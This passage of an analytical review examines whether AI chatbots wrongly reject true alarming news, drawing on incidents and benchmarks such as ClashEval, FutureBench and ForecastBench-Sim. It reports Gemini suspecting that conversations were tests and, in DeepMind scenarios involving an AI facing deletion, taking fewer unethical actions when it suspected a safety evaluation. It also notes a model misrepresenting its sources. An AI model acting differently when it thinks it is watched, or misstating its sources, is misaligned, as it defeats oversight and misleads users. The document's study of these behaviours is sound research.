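ChatGPT's main argument was that the seizure of a head of state would have filled every front page, broken diplomatic relations and led to emergency sessions at the United Nations, and that none of this had happened. This is good reasoning for anyone who can check the news. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes an AI system that judged a video about an asteroid hitting the moon. The system reasoned that such an impact would be major news worldwide, searched for reports, found none and correctly called the video fake. If ChatGPT was relying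 on training text from before the raid, it reached the same kind of conclusion without checking for reports.

A model can reject a true story even after a real search. In another case from the same paper, a model called a genuine construction accident fake because it judged an impalement on a steel bar "highly improbable" and searches found nothing. English-language media may not have covered the place where the accident happened.

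### True search results that the reasoning treats as fiction

Some models answer correctly even though their reasoning rejects the evidence for the answer. Gemini displays a lightly summarised version of the reasoning it writes before answering. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post published on 12 February 2026, includes samples of this reasoning from Gemini 3.0 Pro. When jefftk asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had treated the search results as suspicious because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which it described as "alternate reality or satire".

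Asked about Vance hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, the chatbot reasoned that the results describing Kirk's assassination were "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that the user was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It then planned to answer as though the results were true. When jefftk asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the user wanted predictions or fiction.

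These cases are closer to real disbelief than ChatGPT's denial in January was. ChatGPT apparently never looked for reports of the raid, whereas Gemini had accurate reports and dismissed them in its reasoning. jefftk acknowledges that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a tester who graded only the answers would not have noticed the dismissals. But the reasoning is an imperfect guide to the model's credence. A model that writes "satire" in its reasoning and then answers correctly has evidently made some use of the reports.

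*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also describes a model suspecting that it was being tested. The writer had asked Gemini 3 to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent events in AI. Google's standing instructions gave the model the correct date, 18 November 2025, but its reasoning put that date in the future and treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". In another conversation, its reasoning denied that Gemini 3 existed.

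Developers test models on invented scenarios, often set after the training text ends, but genuine conversations also take place after it ends. A recent date is about as likely in either kind of conversation, so under Bayes' rule it should barely change the odds a model gives to being tested.

Dramatic content, however, may well be more common in tests than in everyday use. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Gemini's reasoning in invented scenarios. In one, an AI system at a fictional company learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the system within seven minutes. Gemini's reasoning described the affair, the strict deadline and a chief executive who was unreachable on a flight as "a classic puzzle setup". The suspicion was correct, but real emergencies also have deadlines and people who can't be reached. If a model doubts a true report of a disaster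 because the report looks like a test, it has an alarm discount, even though nothing resembling fear is involved.

Gemini's behavior also varied with the kind of test it suspected. It took fewer unethical actions when its reasoning described a trap or a safety evaluation, and more when it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. The researchers had no direct evidence that the suspicion caused the difference. If it did, a model that treats a real disaster as a simulation could answer questions about it correctly and still act carelessly in a task that affects people in danger.

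### The Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 was at least as shocking as the raid on Caracas, but in the published examples, chatbots gave false details more often than they denied events. On 2 March, a reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini about the reported death of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. According to Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, both gave detailed accounts, but ChatGPT speculated about matters such as which councils might take over, and Gemini got some key details wrong.

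Gemini 3 also readily accepted that an air strike had hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A blogger asked it to search Farsi and Arabic news the day after the strike. According to woborders.blog's *Worse than useless* (2026), the model presented its answer as a summary of Farsi and Arabic reports, but the first sentence linked to an English-language video and drew on a three-paragraph English article from India. The model probably invented part of the account.

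ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) found that when Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, judged footage of the war, it confused real material with AI-generated material, gave the wrong times and places, and changed its answers depending on the language of the question. These errors don't amount to a general tendency to disbelieve.

In April, the blogger Walker (2026) told a small Chinese model, Qwen 3.5, the current month and gave it a search tool (*qwen on US Aims in Iran*). When asked why the United States had gone to war, the model summarised the government's stated reasons from several news sources and didn't question whether the war was real.

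Models expressed the clearest doubts in examples that don't show whether they could search. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, the software company Opper asked several models whether the March 2026 conflict in Iran was reasonable or imperialist. GPT-5.4 called the premise "shaky" because the question didn't specify a conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that its knowledge didn't extend to March 2026 and that it couldn't verify the details, which is the right response for a model that has no reports of the event. Opper's summary of the debate called the war "hypothetical".

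A second example, Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, concerned a post attributed to Donald Trump that threatened the death of "a whole civilization" unless the Strait of Hormuz reopened. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the post a fabrication, partly on the grounds that nobody had ever fully closed the strait. Opper gives no date for the poll, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the strait was still mostly closed.

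The other three models accepted the quotation, but not all of them recognised the war. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 read the threat as exaggeration about an oil shortage, and GPT-5.4 discussed a closure of the strait as something that might happen. Only Claude Opus 4 read the post as a threat to bomb Iran. A tester who recorded only whether each model believed the quotation would have counted all three as successes.

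In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking Gemini Pro to convert a website. The model offered to add references for statements about "the War", which the user doesn't name, but every link was dead. It then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links.

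No published example appears to show a model calling the Iran war fictional when it had search results confirming it. The samples that jefftk collected earlier in February show that Gemini could make this kind of mistake in its reasoning, but they concern other news.

### Would calm news have met the same disbelief?

Models also often rejected harmless news from the same period, which they should have accepted if alarm caused the denials. When jefftk asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as "fictional projections" in its reasoning, although both existed. The Gemini 3 that edited the newsletter also treated GPT-5 as imaginary.

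ChatGPT made similar mistakes about politics. The blog In That Howling Infinite describes a month of trying to convince it that Sanae Takaichi was prime minister of Japan. The blog also reprints an essay by Abe Gurko about an argument with ChatGPT. In April 2026, ChatGPT told Gurko that Eric Adams was mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. When Gurko showed it the essay, ChatGPT replied that the piece couldn't be published as written because Adams was the mayor. News of a new mayor is hardly a report of serious harm, though some voters may find it alarming.

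Sorting the clearest cases by alarm and by search shows which of the two matters more:

| | No search results of its own | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming news** | ChatGPT 5.1 denied Maduro's capture. | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 confirmed the capture. Qwen 3.5 accepted the Iran war. |
| **Other news** | Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025. | Gemini 3 accepted the year. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.0 Pro called new AI models fictional. |

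The chatbots' answers changed with access to search, but not noticeably with how alarming the news was. Columbia Journalism Review inferred that ChatGPT hadn't searched, though OpenAI didn't confirm this. WIRED also quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who blamed the models' unreliability "in the face of novelty". That explanation applies to ordinary news, such as the election of a new mayor, as well as to alarming news, such as an invasion.

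The rejected claims differed enormously in how improbable they were, given what the models knew. The capture of a foreign president by American forces was very unlikely. A new Japanese prime minister was not, although the choice of Takaichi was harder to foresee. The arrival of 2025 was practically certain. A model with sound doubts about surprising claims would have doubted each in proportion to its improbability, accepting the year at once and hesitating over the capture. The rejected claims all conflict with the world as it was when the training text ended, which the models seem to have treated as the present.

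Models could still discount claims for being alarming, in addition to making this error. A model that flatly denies both a new mayor and an invasion can't deny the invasion any more firmly, so its answers wouldn't show any extra doubt caused by alarm. Stated probabilities might have revealed that doubt.

When ChatGPT argued about Maduro, it gave a reason that sounds like doubting a claim because it is alarming: "When a claim implies a geopolitical earthquake, the burden of proof rises accordingly." ChatGPT was confusing how much an event would matter with how unlikely it is. If it applied that rule, it would discount hugely important good news as well as alarming claims. But the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, and ChatGPT was just as insistent about the mayor of New York, a subject without such geopolitical stakes.

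### Why these incidents can't give a rate

People publish a chatbot's denial of an invasion because it is striking. Suppose that 100,000 people ask about an invasion, another 100,000 ask about a new mayor, and the chatbot wrongly denies each event 1% of the time. If users publish 5% of the 1,000 invasion denials, 0.5% of the 1,000 mayor denials, and none of the 198,000 correct answers, the public record will contain 50 denials of the invasion and 5 of the new mayor. The chatbot will seem ten times as likely to deny the alarming news, although it denies both events equally often.

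WIRED compared a known number of products, and two of the four failed. But even if those four had been a random sample of chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 7% to 93%, and it would apply only to one question on one morning.

Examples of the opposite mistake are just as easy to find. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports a false alarm that came from the AI itself. In August 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, including claims about wars. Someone who read only these stories might conclude that chatbots are far too ready to believe reports of disasters.

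A planned test avoids some of this selection, but its questions still determine which errors it can find. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that Chinese, Iranian and Russian sources had pushed since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but a chatbot that rejected every recent story, including the true ones, would also have done well.

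The incidents may not reveal much about the strongest models of late 2026 either. The newest model among these examples is a small one, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, in an undated complaint titled *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*. The complaint includes the model's own account of how it failed to run a search the user had asked for. It also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025 for some subjects and March 2026 for others. A model like that could know about the raid on Caracas and still deny a less famous event from the same week.

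Denial may not be the usual response when a model is out of date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models about the latest instance of recurring events, such as which city had most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. Models further trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) declined to answer 54% of the questions and made up an answer to only 5%. Published examples may overrepresent denial, because users have little reason to publish a chatbot's admission that it doesn't know.

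## Do models turn away true reports more readily than false ones?

The incidents in which chatbots denied shocking news all concern real events, so they can't show whether models treat true reports worse than false ones. Several groups of researchers have tested models on both true and false reports, though none chose the reports for being alarming. In most of these tests, accepting false reports was a bigger problem than rejecting true ones.

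### Memory against the document

A chatbot that has searched the web can draw on what training left in the model, loosely its memory, and on the text the search returned. Both affect which words the model produces next, and no fixed rule ranks one above the other. In terms of Bayes' rule, memory is the prior and the retrieved text is the evidence. One careless web page should outweigh a fact that appeared once or twice in training, but not one that appeared thousands of times.

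In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how a model's prior knowledge competes with a document it is given. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and the news of March 2024. Each question came with either a real document containing the answer or an altered copy. To alter the copies, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

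When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus switched to the document's error 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. These models are long out of date, but newer tests have also found that models adopt a document's errors more often than they reject its correct answers.

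The models did resist strange values. Without a document, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, at 20 mg for agitated patients. It adopted the correct answer, 30 mg, when given the genuine document. It also adopted 45 mg from an altered copy, but gave 20 mg again when the copy said 300 mg. Across the whole test, models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the truth and the more confident they were in their own answer.

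Wu and colleagues invented all of the outlandish values, so the models were always right to doubt them. The same doubt would have been wrong about the capture of Maduro, which was just as far from what the models remembered but was true.

The later paper *Task Matters* (2025) sorts passages that contradict a model's memory into plausible and implausible ones, according to how readily a person would accept them. Two language models then check that the passages labeled implausible are so. The plausible passages use answers from an existing set of questions, but the implausible ones are made up for the test, so here too a model that rejected everything strange would rarely be wrong.

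### True and false passages about events after the cutoff

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) is the most direct test of true against false reports, with 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,802 come from between November 2024 and April 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all six models tested. Without a passage to read, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of these later questions correctly.

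Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each question. One supports the right answer, one supports a planted wrong answer, and one leaves the question open. Of the false passages, 96.8% are fluent accounts built around a plausible falsehood, and the rest change a number or a name. Automatic checks made sure that each true passage contained the right answer and that each false one contained only the planted answer.

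Lai and Huang then varied the instructions. Under the one they call Baseline, the model should use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it believes if they conflict. Under Verify, it should first check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from the passage or decline to answer. The results for events after the cutoff were as follows:

| | Right answer given after a true passage | Planted answer given after a false passage |
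|---|---|---|
| **Model** | **Baseline → Verify** | **Baseline → Verify** |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% → 78.0% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.6% → 82.4% | 94.1% → 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% → 83.7% | 80.5% → 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% → 63.4% | 93.4% → 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% → 62.5% | 88.8% → 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% → 56.0% | 71.6% → 60.9% |

Under Baseline, Claude 3.7 accepted true and false passages at the same rate, and four of the other five models accepted the false ones more often. This may reflect how the answers were written and graded rather than a preference for falsehoods. Gemini wrote each planted answer to fit a passage, whereas the right answers came from an existing collection and may have been harder to reproduce exactly. Gemini also graded the responses and may have been too strict. When GPT-5.1 regraded 50 responses that Gemini had marked wrong for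 some reason other than giving the planted answer, it judged seven to be right.

We should expect roughly equal rates, because the passages name no source, the models know almost nothing about the events, and both versions are plausible. A careful person who had missed the news couldn't have told them apart either. That person might have declined to answer, but Baseline discouraged this by allowing it only if the model didn't know the answer or had too little information.

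For every model, the Verify instruction reduced right answers after true passages more than it reduced wrong answers after false ones. With Claude 3.7, the reductions were 15.6 and 10.7 percentage points, respectively. Most of the change was a shift to abstention. In 290 cases, Claude 3.7 answered correctly from a true passage under Baseline but declined to answer under Verify. In signal-detection terms, the instruction raised the threshold for accepting a passage and left discernment between true and false passages at about zero.

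If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the Verify instruction helps Claude 3.7 only when more than about 59% of the passages are false, and DeepSeek-V3 only when more than about 81% are. The instruction would do more harm than good for a model reading a news agency's wire, but it might help one reading anonymous posts during a war.

Claude 3.7 seems to have turned away some true reports along with the false ones because it was generally quicker to say that it couldn't answer, not because it disbelieved the news itself. Under Baseline, it also declined to answer 80.9% of the time when the passage left the question open, which was the correct response and the highest rate of the six models. GPT-4.1-mini did so only 27.0% of the time.

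### How memory protects a model, and how an instruction can undo it

Lai and Huang also asked five of the models about 1,827 events from January 2020 to April 2024, before their cutoffs. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the planted answers about these events, compared with 92.0% for the later ones. It adopted 33.1% of the planted answers when it had answered correctly without a passage, and 76.4% when it hadn't. Prior knowledge gives a model very little protection against false reports of very recent events.

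Verify removed much of the protection against planted answers even where the model had it. On the older events, o4-mini adopted the planted answer 87.0% of the time, up from 33.9%. It switched to the planted answer on 976 questions and away from it on six. GPT-5.1's adoption rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and its accuracy after true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

One of the older questions is which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar, both members of Congress, tried to form in April 2021. Under Baseline, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whichever passage it read. Under Verify, which instructs the model to be careful, it declined to answer after the true passage and gave the planted name, "Freedom First Caucus", after the false one. The same instruction led GPT-5.1 to make this double error on 186 (about a fifth) of the 958 questions it had answered correctly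 with both passages under Baseline.

This is probably because Verify tells the model both to check the passage and to treat it as its main evidence, and these instructions work against each other. Lai and Huang tried to separate them with another instruction, Passage-first, which gives the passage priority and doesn't ask for a check. On the 902 newest questions, five models adopted about 97% of the planted answers under Passage-first, and 1.8 to 17.5 percentage points fewer under Verify. The prompts also differ in wording, which could explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that checking reduces gullibility and that giving the passage priority increases it.

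The model's explanation of its answer also didn't show that the answer had changed. Lai and Huang picked 31 questions about later events that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage and under Baseline, but incorrectly under Verify. One question was when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. The correct answer was October 2025, but the false passage said 2028. When Lai and Huang asked o4-mini to state what it knew and compare it with the passage, it still gave the passage's false answer in 27 of the 31 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

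The opposite instruction, Adversarial-Aware, seems to work much better on events before the cutoff than on the newest ones. It tells the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and that it should trust its own knowledge when the two disagree. On events before the cutoff, all five models adopted fewer planted answers, and their accuracy after reading true passages changed by less than a percentage point. On the newest events, o4-mini's adoption of planted answers fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and its accuracy after reading true passages fell by 2.5 percentage points.

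That modest loss may understate the danger, because for most of the new questions the models had no remembered answer that a true passage could contradict. The mayor of New York is a harder case, because an out-of-date model remembers an answer that is now wrong. If it followed Adversarial-Aware exactly, it would keep naming the previous mayor whatever it read, much as ChatGPT did.

FutureBench also doesn't test for the kind of error that made the Maduro case famous. Its questions assume the event happened and ask about a detail, such as a name or a date. A model that accepts whichever name it reads might still deny the whole event if a user mentioned it. Lai and Huang tested single passages without sources, and no human checked the grading. The models they used are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

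### Chatbots with live search

Chatbots with search can compare outlets and look for confirmation, unlike a model given only one passage. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them daily from 9 to 22 February 2026. They used 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's reports from BBC services in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

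Having answers to choose from helped the chatbots. On one day in April, when they had to answer in their own words, their average accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower. Still, these scores are high for news a few hours old, and they would be unlikely if the chatbots generally refused to accept recent events.

Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 71.5% of them, the chatbot found nothing useful or found a source that gave different details. The category closest to disbelief is "inference override", in which the chatbot finds the evidence but replaces it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. It accounts for 123 errors, about 1% of all 12,600 answers.

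Some of those overrides hardly show disbelief. Suzgun and colleagues mention models that replaced an article's 2,500 miles with a standard figure of 4,096 kilometres. But overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of any other model's, which is interesting because Gemini's reasoning had dismissed accurate search results as satire in examples jefftk published. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, overrides affected only about 1.3% of answers.

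Two features of the test probably kept this number low. Each question began by stating the date, which removed the most common cause of the denials that users have published. Each question also offered five versions of a detail, so a model that thought the whole story was fiction still had to choose one and could have chosen correctly. The 1% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a chatbot overrides what it finds when asked a well-formed question, but not of how often it doubts what it finds.

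The chatbots did far worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues took real stories from the BBC's North American service and changed one detail in each to make 100 altered questions, which they put to four of the chatbots. They added a sixth option, that there was too little information to answer. In one story, an avalanche near Lake Tahoe killed six friends and three guides. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one option was the description of the dead, even though that adds up to nine people.

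| | Correct on ordinary questions about the same service's news | Noticed the false premise | Correct on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4** | 96% | 59% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 96% | 80% | 55% |
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet** | 88–96% | 78% | 46% |
| **GPT-5** | 88% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was the best at noticing it, did so 20% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed more than three-quarters of the false premises but still chose a wrong answer to more than half the questions. Grok 4 noticed fewer but answered more questions correctly, apparently because its searches often turned up the right facts anyway.

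These results come from one way of altering questions, in one language, over four days, and Suzgun and colleagues call them suggestive. They do show that a chatbot with search can usually accept false premises, as GPT-5 did, which is the opposite of ChatGPT's error in January, when it rejected a true premise, apparently without searching. The false premises were small changes to real stories, though, which makes them easier to overlook than an invented invasion.

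### Tests made up mostly of falsehoods

Many of the best-known error rates for chatbots cover only their responses to false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false stories. According to Euronews (2025), its August 2025 test found falsehoods in 57% of the answers from Inflection's Pi, 40% of ChatGPT's, 17% of Gemini's and 10% of Claude's. Perplexity's rate rose from zero in 2024 to nearly half.

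Claude's low rate may reflect better judgment, or Claude may just be less likely to accept any story, true or false, as Claude 3.7 seemed to be in FutureBench. The results of NPR's propaganda test could also fit either explanation.

Full Fact's trial has the same limitation, but its list of errors is detailed enough to be useful. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors.

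Only four of the 39 entries describe a model rejecting something real, and two of those concern the same footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. The other two entries involve Grok. It denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and it denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. In most of the remaining entries, a model accepted a fake picture or a false caption.

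That is a ratio of about nine to one, but it doesn't show how much more prone the models are to believe falsehoods than to reject truths. Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, so the models had many chances to accept a falsehood and few to reject a truth.

The list is more useful for comparing alarming falsehoods with harmless ones. Models accepted fake pictures of burning ambulances and an Iranian children's funeral, but also of the Earth from the Artemis II spacecraft and a crater on the moon. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and both Grok and a Gemini model mistook Spanish football fans for protesters in Albania. If these models had a strong tendency to resist alarming claims, it didn't stop them from accepting the alarming ones here. However, the list leaves out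 the claims they handled correctly, so it can't reveal a weaker tendency.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said that Google's own website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT, and that giving a model a link to a post is different from giving it the picture. Both objections are fair for today's consumer products, but they don't affect the comparison between alarming and harmless falsehoods, because Full Fact tested the models on both under the same conditions.

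### A false alarm that reached the military

The most serious known false alarm involving a chatbot came during the war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN that the US military had circulated a false intelligence report that spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

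*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, gives more of CNN's details. According to the article, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, then used AI to turn the findings into a report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

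According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". CNN didn't say what the ship was really carrying, and it couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

This case differs from the errors in FutureBench because nobody is known to have given the chatbot a false report. It apparently read genuine material and drew an alarming conclusion that the material didn't support. Very few cargoes contain nuclear weapons components, so concluding that one does requires strong evidence. A model that consistently played down danger probably wouldn't have made this mistake. But the analyst may have asked a leading question, and people had to believe the answer before any aircraft took off.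 One published mistake also can't show how many real weapons shipments the same chatbot would have missed.

A model's readiness to accept whatever it reads could distort its forecasts in a similar way. An unconfirmed rumour that troops have their orders should raise the forecast probability of an invasion somewhat, but a model that treats the orders as an established fact may raise it far too much. This is an inference from how models handle passages about settled facts, since FutureBench doesn't ask for forecasts. Adding news to a forecasting question may therefore inform a model of a real danger, but may also lead it to believe in one that doesn't exist.

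### Where an alarm discount could still hide

When the models in these experiments have no answer in memory, they accept true and false text at similar rates. When the text contradicts an answer they hold confidently, they accept it less often, and their acceptance falls further as the claim gets stranger. Nobody has sorted these results by how frightening the text is, so they don't show whether alarming claims are treated differently.

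A high average acceptance rate could hide a large alarm discount. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right answer after 13.1% of the true passages about later events, or about 236 of 1,802. If 300 of those events were alarming, all 236 failures could in principle be among them, and the model would have used only about a fifth of the true alarming reports. That is very unlikely, but the published averages don't exclude it.

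Lai and Huang's released data could help answer this question. After people rated how alarming each event is, a tester could compare how often models accept true and false passages at each level of alarm. The passages already share a style and have no named source, so the tester would only need to match the events for improbability. With 300 alarming events, the 95% margin of error on the difference in GPT-5.1's use of true passages would be about 4 percentage points.

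ClashEval's method of altering numbers could provide a second test. A tester could make two copies of each report of a disaster, multiplying the death toll by five in one and dividing it by five in the other. If models rejected the higher toll more often, the reason might be that it is more alarming, but the tester would first have to account for deadlier disasters being rarer.

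## Do models give rare disasters too low a probability?

Some of the earliest evidence suggested that language models lean towards "no" when asked whether something will happen. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training text ended in July 2022. They used questions from a prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees bet play money on future events, and 78 of those questions were open on 1 August 2022. They asked for the probability of each event and then of its opposite, such as "Candidate A becomes president" and "Candidate A does not become president". The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but on average PaLM 2 gave the events about 25% and their opposites about 60%.

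Low guesses earned PaLM 2 a better overall Brier score than the market's:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Events that happened | Events that didn't | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PaLM 2** | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| **Prediction market** | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.133 |

Pratt and colleagues attribute this success to the questions, most of which resolved "no". Forecasting questions usually resolve that way because a "yes" requires a precise condition to be met by a deadline. When the researchers had the model explain its reasoning before answering, its probabilities rose. None of the more elaborate prompts they tried scored better than the basic one.

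But these results don't show that PaLM 2 gave the events too little credence. Its average estimate was 25%, and the scores imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened. The model did worse on the opposites of those events, giving them an average of 60% when about 75% came true. The market beat the model on a weighted score that Pratt and colleagues also calculated, but that score counts each event that happened about three times as heavily as each one that didn't, so a forecaster can improve its score by overstating probabilities.

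A model that habitually gives low numbers will give too little credence to whatever the question describes. It will underestimate the chance of war if asked "Will war break out?" but overestimate it if asked "Will the ceasefire hold?", because it gives peace too low a probability. An alarm discount would lower the implied probability of war under both wordings, so a test for this discount should ask each question both ways.

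### Parity with superforecasters

Models have become much better forecasters since PaLM 2. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test on real questions. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

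The claim is disputed. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate their performance statistically, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, reports that professional forecasters still ranked above individual bots on the leaderboard of the forecasting platform Metaculus.

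Even if no one disputed that models match superforecasters on ForecastBench, that would be little evidence about how well they predict rare disasters. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and from Yahoo! Finance, but its headline ranking averages them with everything else. Giving a disaster 1% when it deserves 5% barely affects an average Brier score, as shown earlier. Superforecasters could also underrate the same disasters.

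Disasters are too rare for real events to test a model's probabilities quickly. Suppose a model gives 100 warnings a 1% chance each, and the true chance is 3%. About three disasters would be expected, but there would be an 8% chance of seeing three or more even if the model were right. With 300 warnings and nine disasters, the chance of seeing at least that many falls to about 0.4%. These calculations assume that the warnings are independent, but wars and market crashes tend to cluster.

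### Cities replayed a thousand times

A simulated world avoids the shortage because a tester can replay it many times from the same point. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* using Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They let 15 cities run without a mayor, paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, and ran it forward 1,000 times from each pause with different random numbers. If a flood struck in 12 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability, q, was about 1.2%.

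Twenty-four models read a report on each paused city, which covered its recent history and any disasters so far. They answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, from three to ten game years, such as whether there would be an earthquake or a nuclear plant would melt down. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a q above zero and no higher than 5%.

To score these rare events, Lee and colleagues used excess bits. This version of the logarithmic score measures how much more surprised a forecaster would be, on average, than one who knew q. For a forecast f,

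excess bits = q × log₂(q / f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − f))

The excess Brier score, (f − q)², makes the same comparison with squared errors. If the true chance of a meltdown is 1%, the two scores are:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.261 |

If the true probability of a meltdown is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% is ten times too low, but the Brier penalty for that error is only one-twentieth of the penalty for a forecast of 5%. Under the logarithmic score, measured in bits, the two errors are similar in size.

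Every model gave the rare events too high a probability on average. The mean q was 1.5%, while the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.048 bits, which is about the loss from forecasting 7% when the true probability is 1.5%. Always forecasting 5% would have beaten all 24 models, although choosing that number requires knowing that no q in the set exceeds 5%.

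More capable models overshot less. The rank correlation between a model's mean forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.68. None of the mean forecasts fell below the truth, though at least some should have if models had a strong tendency to dismiss rare events.

Not all of the rare events were disasters, though. The 25 questions also covered whether the population would reach a record high and whether the city would rise to a higher class, such as from town to city. Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by probability and didn't report results for disasters separately. The models also had information showing that the forecasts were about a game. A habit of reassuring people about real dangers might not affect forecasts of simulated ones, such as a monster attack.

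### Would a good forecaster also look alarmist?

Choosing questions by their low true probability can make a well-calibrated forecaster appear to exaggerate danger, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. For example, 100 cities might have identical reports. A flood has a 1% chance in 90 of them and, because of something the reports leave out, a 31% chance in the other ten. A forecaster who sees only the reports should say 4% for every city, and would be perfectly calibrated. But a tester who examines only cities where the true chance is at most 5% will see only the 90 cities with a 1% chance, so the forecaster will appear to exaggerate the danger fourfold.

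The models in ForecastBench-Sim were in a similar position. They read a report that omitted some details of the game, whereas the replays started from everything stored in it. Some of the models' overshoot was therefore unavoidable.

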